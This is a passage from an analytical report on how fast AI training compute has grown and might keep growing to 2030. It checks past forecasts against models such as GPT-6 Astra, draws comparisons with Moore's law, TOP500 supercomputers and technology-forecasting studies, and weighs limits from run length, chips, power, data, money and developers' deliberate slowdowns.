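| Grok-3, February 2025 | 2.1 x 10^26 | 6.1 x 10^26 | 7 x 10^25 to 3 x 10^27 | 4.6 x 10^26 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 3.6 x 10^26 | 1.1 x 10^27 | 1 x 10^26 to 6 x 10^27 | about 5 x 10^26 |
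| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 1.8 x 10^27 | 7.2 x 10^27 | 4 x 10^26 to 5 x 10^28 | nearly 10^27 |

The first two rows are much weaker evidence than a forecast made in 2020 would have been. Epoch AI derived its range of 4x to 5x from data up to May 2024, which already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the two models used here to test it. Epoch AI also produced the compute estimates for both models.

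Using only data from before GPT-3 would have given a much wider range of predictions. The top of the range is about nine times the bottom for GPT-4, and more than a hundred times for GPT-6 Astra. Both models fall inside the range, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the range is so wide. A forecaster interested in the largest models would probably have chosen the frontier rate of 6.9x and overestimated Astra by a factor of about 50. The rate for notable models, which seems less suitable, would have underestimated it by a factor of only about two.

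The last three rows are a fairer test. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x per year as a baseline for future growth and thought that rate was likely to hold in the near term, barring new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs. Grok-3 and Grok 4 came out later, and the computing power used to train each fell between the 4x and 5x projections.

GPT-6 Astra is below both lines, by a factor of almost two at 4x per year and about seven at 5x. The gap at 4x is small, because that line passed 10^27 FLOP in April 2026, only five months before Astra's release, and developers can easily take five months longer to finish a cluster or a model. The 5x line passed 10^27 FLOP in June 2025, 15 months before the release.

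Uncertainty about Astra's compute could explain the smaller gap but not the larger one. If the newspaper figure is right, the record for training compute has grown about 3.6x per year since GPT-3. If the true figure is three times higher, the rate is 4.3x, which is still below 5x. If it is a third as large, the rate is about 3.1x.

An undisclosed larger run could also close the gap. To reach the 4x-per-year line, it would need about 480,000 H100-equivalents for 110 days, at 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers. At least two sites had that much capacity by late May 2026. To reach the 5x line, it would need about 1.9 million, or half that with 8-bit numbers. The largest single site had 760,000 in May, so a developer would have had to combine several sites or train for much longer. It is therefore quite possible that the true record kept up with 4x per year, but unlikely that it kept up with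 5x.

This comparison also depends on the starting point. Growth of 4x and 5x a year from Gemini Ultra's 5 x 10^25 FLOP gives 2.2 x 10^27 and 4.1 x 10^27 for September 2026, about two and four times Astra's compute. This starting point makes the 4x forecast look slightly worse and the 5x forecast better.

Extrapolating from one company's flagship models would have been even less accurate. A line through OpenAI's five main GPT models up to 2024 rises 10.9x per year, though Epoch AI warned that so few points made it "incredibly noisy". Extending that line from GPT-4 gives 8 x 10^28 FLOP for September 2026. Another common rule of thumb was that OpenAI used about 100 times as much compute for each whole-numbered generation. By that rule, GPT-6 would have used 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, but it actually used about 50 times as much.

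### Forecasts from 2025

Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5 was based partly on how fast post-training was growing. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, so developers can increase post-training many times over while hardly changing the total.

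This could not last long, because by one estimate developers were scaling up the new post-training methods tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million becomes $200 million in eight months, and any further increase raises the cost of the whole run.

If the newspaper figure is right, OpenAI's training compute grew about 6x per year between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But Epoch AI had predicted only that it would rise, which is much easier to get right than a number.

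Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected how many notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It assumed that the compute used in the largest training run would keep growing 4.6x per year, and that other models would be spread below the largest as they had been in the past. The central projection was about 10 models by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. The projection for the start of 2027 was 10 if investment stalled and 80 if it boomed.

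The assumed growth rate of 4.6x per year already looks too high for the first year and a half. Growth at that rate from Grok-3, the only model above 10^26 FLOP in the data at the time, would reach almost 5 x 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, about five times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. Part of that gap comes from starting at Grok-3, which was a large jump in compute.

The projected number of models above 10^26 FLOP is harder to check. Public estimates put Grok-3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra above that threshold, while Anthropic says that most of its 2026 Claude models did not exceed it. This suggests a count at or below the low scenario. But the projection covers only models whose compute outsiders can estimate, and in 2023 those were just 44 of 70 notable base models. If developers have become more secretive since then, the published count could stay far below 30 even if the real number is higher.

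## How long have other exponential trends in technology lasted?

Some exponential trends in technology have lasted for decades, though rarely at a constant rate. Moore's law slowed in the 1970s and has kept roughly the same pace since. The combined speed of the world's top supercomputers grew about 1.8x per year for two decades and has grown about 1.4x per year since. Training compute has grown much faster than either, largely because companies kept spending more, so these precedents are only a rough guide to how long its growth might last.

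### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years and bring the number to about 65,000 by 1975. The prediction held up fairly well, but in 1975 Moore lowered his forecast for future growth to a doubling every two years, or 1.4x per year. He attributed the earlier growth to larger chips, finer features, and layouts that wasted less space, and by then little wasted space remained.

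The slower rate, a doubling about every two years, has lasted for about half a century. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell, from 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. The transistor count therefore doubled 26 times in 52 years.

Other benefits of smaller transistors did not last as long. For decades, engineers could raise a processor's clock speed, the number of cycles it runs per second, without using more power, because smaller transistors needed less. This trend, called Dennard scaling, ended between 2005 and 2007. According to The Next Platform (2019), transistors had become so small that leaking current made chips overheat at higher speeds. Processors now rarely run much above 3.5 GHz.

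Transistors kept shrinking, so manufacturers put more cores (separate processing units) on each chip. Doubling the clock speed reliably doubles a program's speed, but doubling the number of cores helps only if the program can split its work between them. Neural network computations are easy to split, so AI developers lost less from the shift to more cores than most users.

### The slowdown in supercomputers

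The TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest known supercomputers twice a year since June 1993. It ranks them using Linpack, a test in which a machine solves a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. The table shows the combined speed of all 500 systems, in units of 10^15 FLOP/s.

| List | Combined speed | Growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 0.00117 | – |
| June 2014 | 274 | 1.80x |
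| June 2018 | 1,210 | 1.45x |
| November 2025 | 14,990 | 1.40x |
| November 2026 | 19,570 | 1.31x |

The speeds for 1993 and 2018 come from slides by TOP500 (2018), and the speed for 2014 comes from the World Economic Forum's *The 10 most powerful supercomputers* (2015). The last two speeds come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) and Компьютерное Обозрение's *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (2026).

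The combined performance of the supercomputers on the Top500 list grew about 1,000-fold every 11 years until 2013, according to a chart by the list's co-founder Erich Strohmaier, described in Data Center Knowledge's *Top500* (2020). Since June 2014 it has grown 1.41x per year, doubling every two years. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) also finds a clear break in 2013, followed by growth in line with Moore's law.

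A forecaster who had extended the earlier growth rate of 1.8x per year from June 2014 would have expected about 4 x 10^20 FLOP/s by November 2026, about 20 times the actual total. Growth stayed exponential throughout, but its rate fell, which was enough to cause this error.

The cause of the slowdown is partly clear. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, divided the growth into speed per processor and number of processors. They used new systems without GPUs or other special processors. Speed per processor grew 1.45x per year throughout, because extra cores made up for the stalled clock speeds. But growth in the number of processors fell from 1.29x per year to 1.07x after 2008:

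*before: 1.45 x 1.29 ≈ 1.87x per year*

*after: 1.45 x 1.07 ≈ 1.55x per year*

These products are close to the measured growth rates of the slowest system on the list, which fell from 1.91x to 1.55x per year. Supercomputer growth slowed mainly because buyers added processors less quickly than before.

Why they stopped is less certain. An early explanation was the recession that began in 2007, but the slowdown long outlasted it. In 2019 Strohmaier attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. In this account, the bottom of the list slowed first, in 2008, because many of those machines belonged to businesses that would not buy unless the gain in performance justified the price. Government laboratories had stable budgets and could save for an extra year or two to buy a larger machine. Their purchases kept the total growing at its earlier rate until 2013.

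Since growth in speed per processor did not slow in the 2015 data, the end of Dennard scaling must have slowed the TOP500 list's growth in some other way, most plausibly through the power and cost of large machines. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, found no definitive cause but considered power a major limitation. The highest power draw on the list rose from about 2 MW in 2007 to almost 18 MW in 2017. A computing centre that reaches its power limit has to build a larger facility, wait for more efficient chips or rent computers elsewhere. Owners also kept their machines for longer, which slowed the list's growth further.

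The current rate may understate progress in computing as a whole, because the list omits most of the largest AI clusters. Only 27 systems were new in November 2026, the fewest in the list's 33 years. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centres taking up new hardware. Microsoft's Eagle, with 14,400 H100 chips, ranked seventh in June 2026 at 0.56 x 10^18 FLOP/s. At the same speed per chip, the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus in March 2025 would have scored about 7.8 x 10^18 FLOP/s, more than three times the score of LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the list.

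### Tests on dozens of technologies

Two computing trends are a small sample, and both are famous because they lasted. Nagy and colleagues (2013) studied a broader set of 62 technologies, using yearly records of cost and production. They fitted a formula to the early part of each record, used it to forecast the later part, and compared the forecast with what happened, a method called hindcasting.

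One study compared six forecasting formulas, including generalised versions of two well-known laws. Under Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but "Moore's law is not far behind" (study quoted in *Technological Parasitism*, 2019). The two laws are hard to tell apart because production also tends to grow exponentially, so each doubling takes about the same time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

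Nagy and colleagues concluded that technological progress can be forecast, with errors that grow the further ahead one forecasts. But they assumed that a technology that departs from its trend line soon returns to it. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) argued that this assumption was wrong and replaced it with a random walk with drift.

In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so the effect of a shock persists. Suppose training compute normally grows 4x per year but only doubles in one bad year. If growth then returns to 4x, compute stays at half the level it would otherwise have reached. If compute instead tended to return to its trend line, a forecaster would expect unusually fast growth to make up the loss.

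Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, computer hardware, household goods and foods, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the five most recent yearly changes. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the random-walk model predicted. After adjustment for each technology's variability, errors for products as different as transistors and beer followed roughly the same distribution.

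Squared forecast errors were still about twice as large as the simplest version of the random walk predicted, because good years tended to cluster together, as did bad years. There was also some evidence that, more than 11 years ahead, progress was slower than forecast.

Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies probably makes forecasting look easier than it is. They used the full records to decide which technologies had improved, so they excluded cases such as nuclear power, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting from the middle of a record could not have known which technologies to leave out.

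### How fast forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond's basic formula for the variance of the forecast error, on a logarithmic scale, is

*variance = K² x (t + t²/m)*

Here *t* is the number of years ahead, *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The formula has two parts because the forecast has two sources of error.

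The error in a forecast *t* years ahead has two parts. The first comes from new yearly shocks, which are independent and each have variance *K²*, so their total variance is *K² x t*. The second comes from the estimated drift, which is slightly wrong because it is an average over only *m* past years. The drift error has variance *K²/m*, and the forecast multiplies that error by *t*, so it adds *K² x t²/m* to the variance. More data can shrink only the second part.

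This example applies the formula to training compute, using 15 years of data and average growth of 4.4x per year. *K* has to be assumed, because there is no consistent yearly record of the largest runs. The example sets it to 0.6, which means growth would be between 2.4x and 8x in about two years out of three.

There are two rough checks on that value. The first treats the record runs from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra as a random walk, adjusted for the unequal gaps between them. This gives about 0.6, but it is based on only five steps. The second uses Farmer and Lafond's finding that faster-improving technologies improve less steadily. Their values of *K* range from 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for memory chips to 0.83 for DNA sequencing. Extending their two fitted curves to growth of 4.4x per year gives 0.7 or 1.1, so 0.6 may be too low.

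For a five-year forecast, *t + t²/m* is 5 + 25/15, or 6.67. Multiplying its square root, 2.58, by 0.6 gives a standard deviation of 1.55. With so few years of data, a 90% range extends 1.76 standard deviations each way instead of the usual 1.64. That is 2.73 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of e^2.73, about 15.

| Years ahead | Central growth in compute | 90% range with K = 0.6 | Factor either way, K = 0.6 | Factor either way, K = 0.3 |
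|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19x | 4x to 95x | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1,600x | 110x to 25,000x | 15 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.7 million x | 36,000x to 200 million x | 75 | 8.6 |

The last column shows the result if training compute were about as steady as the price of hard disks. Even then, the top of the ten-year range is about 75 times the bottom. With *K* at 0.6, the top is more than 5,000 times the bottom.

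The average growth rate becomes more certain over longer periods because fast and slow years partly cancel out, although total growth becomes less certain. With *K* at 0.6, the range for the average is 2.0x to 9.7x per year over two years, but 2.9x to 6.8x per year over ten.

If good and bad years come in runs, as they did in Farmer and Lafond's data, the ten-year factor rises from 75 to about 300. For training compute, good years may instead tend to be followed by bad ones, since a company that builds a much larger cluster often waits a while before the next jump. Some shocks would then cancel out, and the ranges in the table would be too wide.

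### Is training compute the same kind of trend?

Training compute has grown 4.4x per year, faster than any technology in Farmer and Lafond's data improved, so their study has no example of such a rate lasting. The fastest technology they studied, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3x cheaper per year over 13 years, and transistors became 1.6x cheaper per year over 38 years.

The source of the growth is also different. Falling prices and denser chips come mostly from accumulated engineering knowledge, which a manufacturer keeps once it has learned to make a smaller transistor. Growth in training compute depends partly on spending, and a company that spends $500 million on one training run has to find the same amount again for the next run just to keep its budget level.

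Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute between GPT-3 and Grok 4, measured on a logarithmic scale. Compute grew 4.2x per year because spending grew 2.9x per year and the compute bought per dollar grew 1.44x. Spending cannot keep rising at that rate forever. If it did, a single training run would go from $500 million for Grok 4 in 2025 to about $20 trillion in 2035.

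If spending on the largest training run stopped growing and hardware kept improving at the same pace, training compute would grow 1.44x per year, doubling about every 23 months. That is close to its pace before 2010. Ten years of such growth would multiply compute by 38, compared with 1.7 million at 4.2x per year.

The TOP500 slowdown is a small-scale precedent. Supercomputer performance had grown faster than processor performance because buyers also kept adding more processors. When the number of processors nearly stopped rising, growth fell most of the way back to the rate at which processors were improving.

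Farmer and Lafond's formula does not predict a change like that because it assumes constant drift. Their data included sudden changes in trend, which added to the errors they measured, but these changes were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. The risk of a ruined forecast is greater for training compute. OpenAI's 2018 trend, for example, was based on five years of data. With *K* at 0.6, the formula gives a 90% range of a factor of about 600 in either direction for a forecast nine years ahead, but by 2026 the trend line was about 300,000 times too high.

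The growth rate could continue even if one source of growth stops, because others can replace it. When processor clock speeds stalled around 2006, for example, extra cores kept speed per processor growing 1.45x per year. Training compute also has several sources of growth, including faster chips, more chips, longer runs and less precise number formats. If runs stop getting longer, a developer could keep to the trend by using a larger cluster.

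Some of these replacements are one-time gains. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, is 9.6 times as fast on a version of the Linpack test that allows less precise numbers as on the standard version, but a developer that has already switched to low precision cannot make the same gain again. More chips and longer runs both cost money, so neither can replace growth in spending. To keep training compute growing 4.2x per year on a flat budget, compute per dollar would have to improve 4.2x per year instead of 1.44x, far faster than transistor prices ever fell for long.

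## What could slow or sustain the growth up to 2030?

None of the physical limits that Epoch AI has studied rules out growth of about 4x per year until 2030. The economic limits look tighter. The largest training runs are nearing the length beyond which extending them is no longer worthwhile, each new record takes a bigger share of the world's AI chips, and spending on AI computing is already close to 1% of world output. Developers can also choose to slow down, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

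### Run length

A developer that wants a model ready by a certain date can train it for longer only by starting earlier, with older chips and older algorithms. Past some point, the extra training time is worth less than the better technology the developer would have had by waiting. In the simplest version of this argument, the developer commits to its chips and methods on the first day. If the two together improve at a continuous rate *r* per year, a run lasting *d* years does useful work in proportion to

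*d x e^(−rd)*

This is largest when *d* equals 1/*r*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x per year and compute per dollar grows 1.35x per year. The rate *r* is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, which makes the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because algorithmic progress could be anywhere from 2x to 6x per year.

In a sample of 38 frontier language models released since 2020, run length grew 1.4x per year. Epoch AI calculates that this trend will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The later dates may be more realistic, because GPT-6 Astra's run lasted about 110 days if the assumptions used earlier are right, and growth of 1.4x per year from there would reach the limit in spring 2029.

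On the other hand, the limit may be getting shorter. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate measures capabilities rather than algorithms, but if algorithmic progress also doubled in pace, from 3x to 9x per year, the best length would fall to 4.8 months.

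Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow only as fast as cluster throughput, at about 2.4x to 2.7x per year instead of 4x. The estimate rises to 3.0x if run length has grown only 1.4x per year. If growth dropped from 4x to 2.5x per year in May 2027, the largest run at the end of 2030 would use less than a fifth of the compute it would have used with continued 4x growth.

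Developers can make up the difference by training across several sites or by enlarging their clusters faster. They show some sign of doing the latter, as the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3x per year since August 2024.

### The supply of chips

The world's stock of AI computing capacity grew about 3.3x per year between 2022 and early 2026. The capacity added each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and a lull between chip generations could explain the apparent slowdown.

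When the computing capacity added each year grows 2.5x annually, the total stock soon grows at that rate too, because older chips become a small part of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 13 million were new. If additions grew 2.5x in 2026, manufacturers will have sold a total of 53 million by the end of the year. On that assumption, and allowing three months for installation, about 33 million were running in September. GPT-6 Astra's cluster, at about 250,000 H100-equivalents, was then 0.75% of the world's working capacity.

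If the compute used for the largest training run grows 5x per year while the world's stock of chips grows 2.5x, and runs don't get longer, that run's share of the stock doubles every year. How long that can last depends on how many chips one company can get and how many of them it will use to train one model.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers in December 2025. The last column compares them with the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were operating at the time.

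| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they used less than 40% of the total. Much of the rest went to companies outside this group, advertising and recommendation systems, and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

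Inside a laboratory, large training runs compete for compute with experiments and with serving users. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and about half for research and development. In 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments, not final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute that year. Epoch AI estimates that for AI as a whole, training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of the power.

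The time until the largest run reaches a given share of the world's chips is

*years = ln(final share / starting share) / ln(growth of run / growth of stock)*

If the computing power used in the largest training run grows 5x a year and total AI capacity grows 2.5x a year, the run's share of that capacity doubles each year. Rising from 0.75% to 5% would then take ln(6.67)/ln(2), or 2.7 years. The table starts in September 2026 and gives three possible ceilings on this share. The highest, about 27%, comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which assumed the leading company might hold a third of AI capacity and devote as much as 80% of it to one run.

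| Ceiling for one run | How a company could reach it | 5x per year lasts until | 4x per year lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of world capacity | 20% of the world's chips, a quarter of them on one run | mid-2029 | autumn 2030 |
| 10% | 20% of the world's chips, half of them on one run | mid-2030 | early 2032 |
| 26% | 33% of the world's chips, 80% of them on one run | late 2031 | early 2034 |

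The first row is closest to how laboratories behave now. Under its assumptions, 5x growth would end before 2030, but it could last until spring 2031 if the stock went back to growing 3.3x per year.

One company could plausibly hold 20% of the world's computing power. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, faster than the world total grew. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's chips and grow 4x per year while the world total grows 3x. They would double their share in about two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. If the world total grew 2.5x per year instead, they would reach 80% in three years. Once they reached that share, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

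Competition for chips is already noticeable. By May 2026 the price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year, and Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion per year. Epoch AI found that users' demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, which leaves fewer chips for training. Newer hardware relieves some of that pressure because it is improving faster at running AI agents than at raw arithmetic. The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for 8-bit operations.

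### Power

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing 4x per year until 2030, and concluded that a training run of about 2 x 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

| Constraint | Available by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 x 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 x 10^28 to 2 x 10^30 |
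| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 x 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 x 10^28 to 2 x 10^32 |
| Communication delay | – | 3 x 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1-405B, which was trained on 16,000 chips that needed 27 MW, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 x 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 GW.

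The third gain depends on run length. Three times Llama's 72 days is about seven months, which is within the 8.6-month limit but about twice the 110 days assumed for GPT-6 Astra. A 110-day run would need about 11 GW. However, efficiency has improved faster than the 1.28x per year assumed in Epoch AI's study. It has risen 1.34x per year in leading AI supercomputers and about 1.4x per year at the record sites.

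Laboratories have obtained power faster than the study expected. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that AI data centres in the United States could have about 30 GW by 2030, and that the leading company might have a third of that, or 10 GW. OpenAI finished 2023 with 0.2 GW of capacity, tripled that to 0.6 GW over the next year, and had 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. The company now forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, three years earlier than Epoch AI's estimate for the leading company. Outside forecasts gave OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, about what the study's 2030 training run would need, though that power would be spread over many sites and uses.

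Single campuses are also on course. If Colossus 2 used as much power per unit of computing as OpenAI's 2025 fleet, its 1.5 million H100-equivalents would draw about 1.6 GW, or somewhat less with newer chips. If power at the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, a 5 GW campus would open during 2028. Companies that can't get enough power from the grid can build their own gas or solar plants. Epoch AI estimated that such a plant would take three to five years from the decision to build it, and that power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the chips. A company that wants its own plant for a training run in 2030 therefore has to decide by about 2027.

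### Building time

Larger projects take longer to build, and investors like to see returns from one before they commit to the next. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and finishing the product. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x per year. That trend leads to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035, reducing average growth over the decade from 2.2x to about 1.5x per year.

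There is little sign of this yet. OpenAI expected to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, and the record for the largest site roughly doubled between May and November 2026. But when companies planned the sites that opened in 2026, projects were smaller, so the effect would appear only later. Companies can also shorten the wait by starting a new site before the last one has earned anything, at the risk of building too much.

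### Data

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of text and would grow 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the usable total. After adjusting for quality and repeated passes through the same data, Epoch AI put the total at 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens.

How large a run this can support depends on how many tokens a model needs for each parameter. Epoch AI's figures imply roughly 12 to 16. The argument about Mythos described earlier used 120 per active parameter, because mixture-of-experts models need more data. With that ratio, parameters equal tokens divided by 120, and the rule of thumb becomes

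*compute = 6 x (tokens / 120) x tokens = tokens² / 20*

The same data would then be enough only for runs of 8 x 10^27 to 2 x 10^31 FLOP. A run of 2 x 10^29 FLOP is well inside that range, but it would need 2,000 trillion tokens, several times the text on today's indexed web. Data is therefore a more serious constraint than it seemed in 2024, at least for pretraining.

Developers have ways around a shortage of training data. They can use models to write more text, which Epoch AI thought could increase the supply substantially, or put more compute into reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. They can also train a larger model on less data than would be ideal, so a shortage would make extra compute less useful before it made larger training runs impossible.

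### Communication delay

A network's layers must run one after another, so each training step takes some minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. Larger batches let each step process more data, but beyond the critical batch size the extra data does little to reduce the number of steps needed. Since a training run of fixed duration has time for only a certain number of steps, this limits how much computing power it can use effectively.

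This limit is far off because the number of training steps grows slowly with compute. If the critical batch size rises with the square root of the data, and the best amount of data rises with the square root of compute, the number of steps rises only with the fourth root of compute. A run 600 times as large as GPT-6 Astra's would need about five times as many steps. That run would use 6 x 10^29 FLOP, a fifth of the lowest ceiling in Epoch AI's range. Shorter runs would lower the ceiling, as would larger models if they need more time per step, but faster links between chips would raise it.

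### Money

Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion per year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% per year, and it now takes most of their operating profits. Because chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, the increased spending buys roughly 2.2x as much new capacity as the year before, close to the measured growth of 2.5x.

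Even that pace is hard to sustain. If compute per dollar improves 1.4x per year, additions can grow 2.5x per year only if spending grows about 1.8x per year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, spending would reach about $10 trillion in 2030, nearly a tenth of today's world output. For the world's capacity to grow 4x per year, spending would have to grow almost 2.9x per year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $20 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts speeding up the whole economy dramatically.

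Laboratories' own budgets have kept up with the growth in training compute so far. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown 4x per year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's has grown 3x per year. Tripling the budget while compute per dollar improves 1.4x gives about 4x as much compute. Revenue pays for part of the spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its stock-market debut in November raised another $81 billion, which would cover slightly less than one year of compute if spending keeps growing 4x per year, or about two years at the third-quarter rate.

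The cost of a final run leaves more room for growth. At Grok 4's cost per operation, adjusted for the fall in computing prices since then, GPT-6 Astra's run would have cost about $0.65 billion, or twice that at a rental price of $2 per H100-hour. That is 1% to 3% of the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026. If the computing power used for the largest run grew 4x per year, that run would cost about $40 billion in 2030, still less than OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. But if the final run stayed at 1.3% of the budget, OpenAI would have to spend $3 trillion on computing in 2030. The trend can continue on a realistic budget only if final runs take up a much larger share of it.

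If world spending on AI computing instead stayed at its 2026 level, new capacity would still grow 1.4x per year as chips improve. About 315 million H100-equivalents would be running in late 2030, ten times as many as in September 2026. If the computing power used for the largest training run grew 2.5x per year, that run would need 3% of them. It would need 20% if growth were 4x per year, and half if it were 5x. A stall in investment would therefore make 5x growth practically impossible, but slower growth could continue.

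Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also concludes that the main trends can continue to 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not. Substantial automation of AI research could change the trends too.

### Smaller models and reinforcement learning

A company with enough chips and money for a larger training run may still choose a smaller one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 and Anthropic did with most of its 2026 models. A smaller model is cheaper to serve, which matters more when serving users takes up half the company's chips.

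It is unclear how much this will hold back the largest runs. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, and OpenAI followed GPT-5 with a much larger run for GPT-6 Astra. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given result, but they also make each additional operation more valuable, so a developer may train either a smaller model or a much better one.

### Deliberate restraint

Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay on 30 November. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, no specific incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than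 100 technical employees from work such as pretraining and reinforcement learning to projects that include alignment.

Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is small relative to the compute trend, since training compute growing at 4x per year increases by only about 17% in six weeks. It also won't necessarily make the training run smaller, because Anthropic may have more chips by January than it had in November. Repeated delays would matter more. If a company released a new generation of models every 32 weeks instead of every 26, with the same increase in compute each time, growth would fall from 4x per year to 3.1x.

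In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

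On 22 November, OpenAI made its own proposal, which is to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The logarithm of perplexity is the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each correct token. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If these are natural logarithms, such a model gives the correct next token a geometric-mean probability of about one half.

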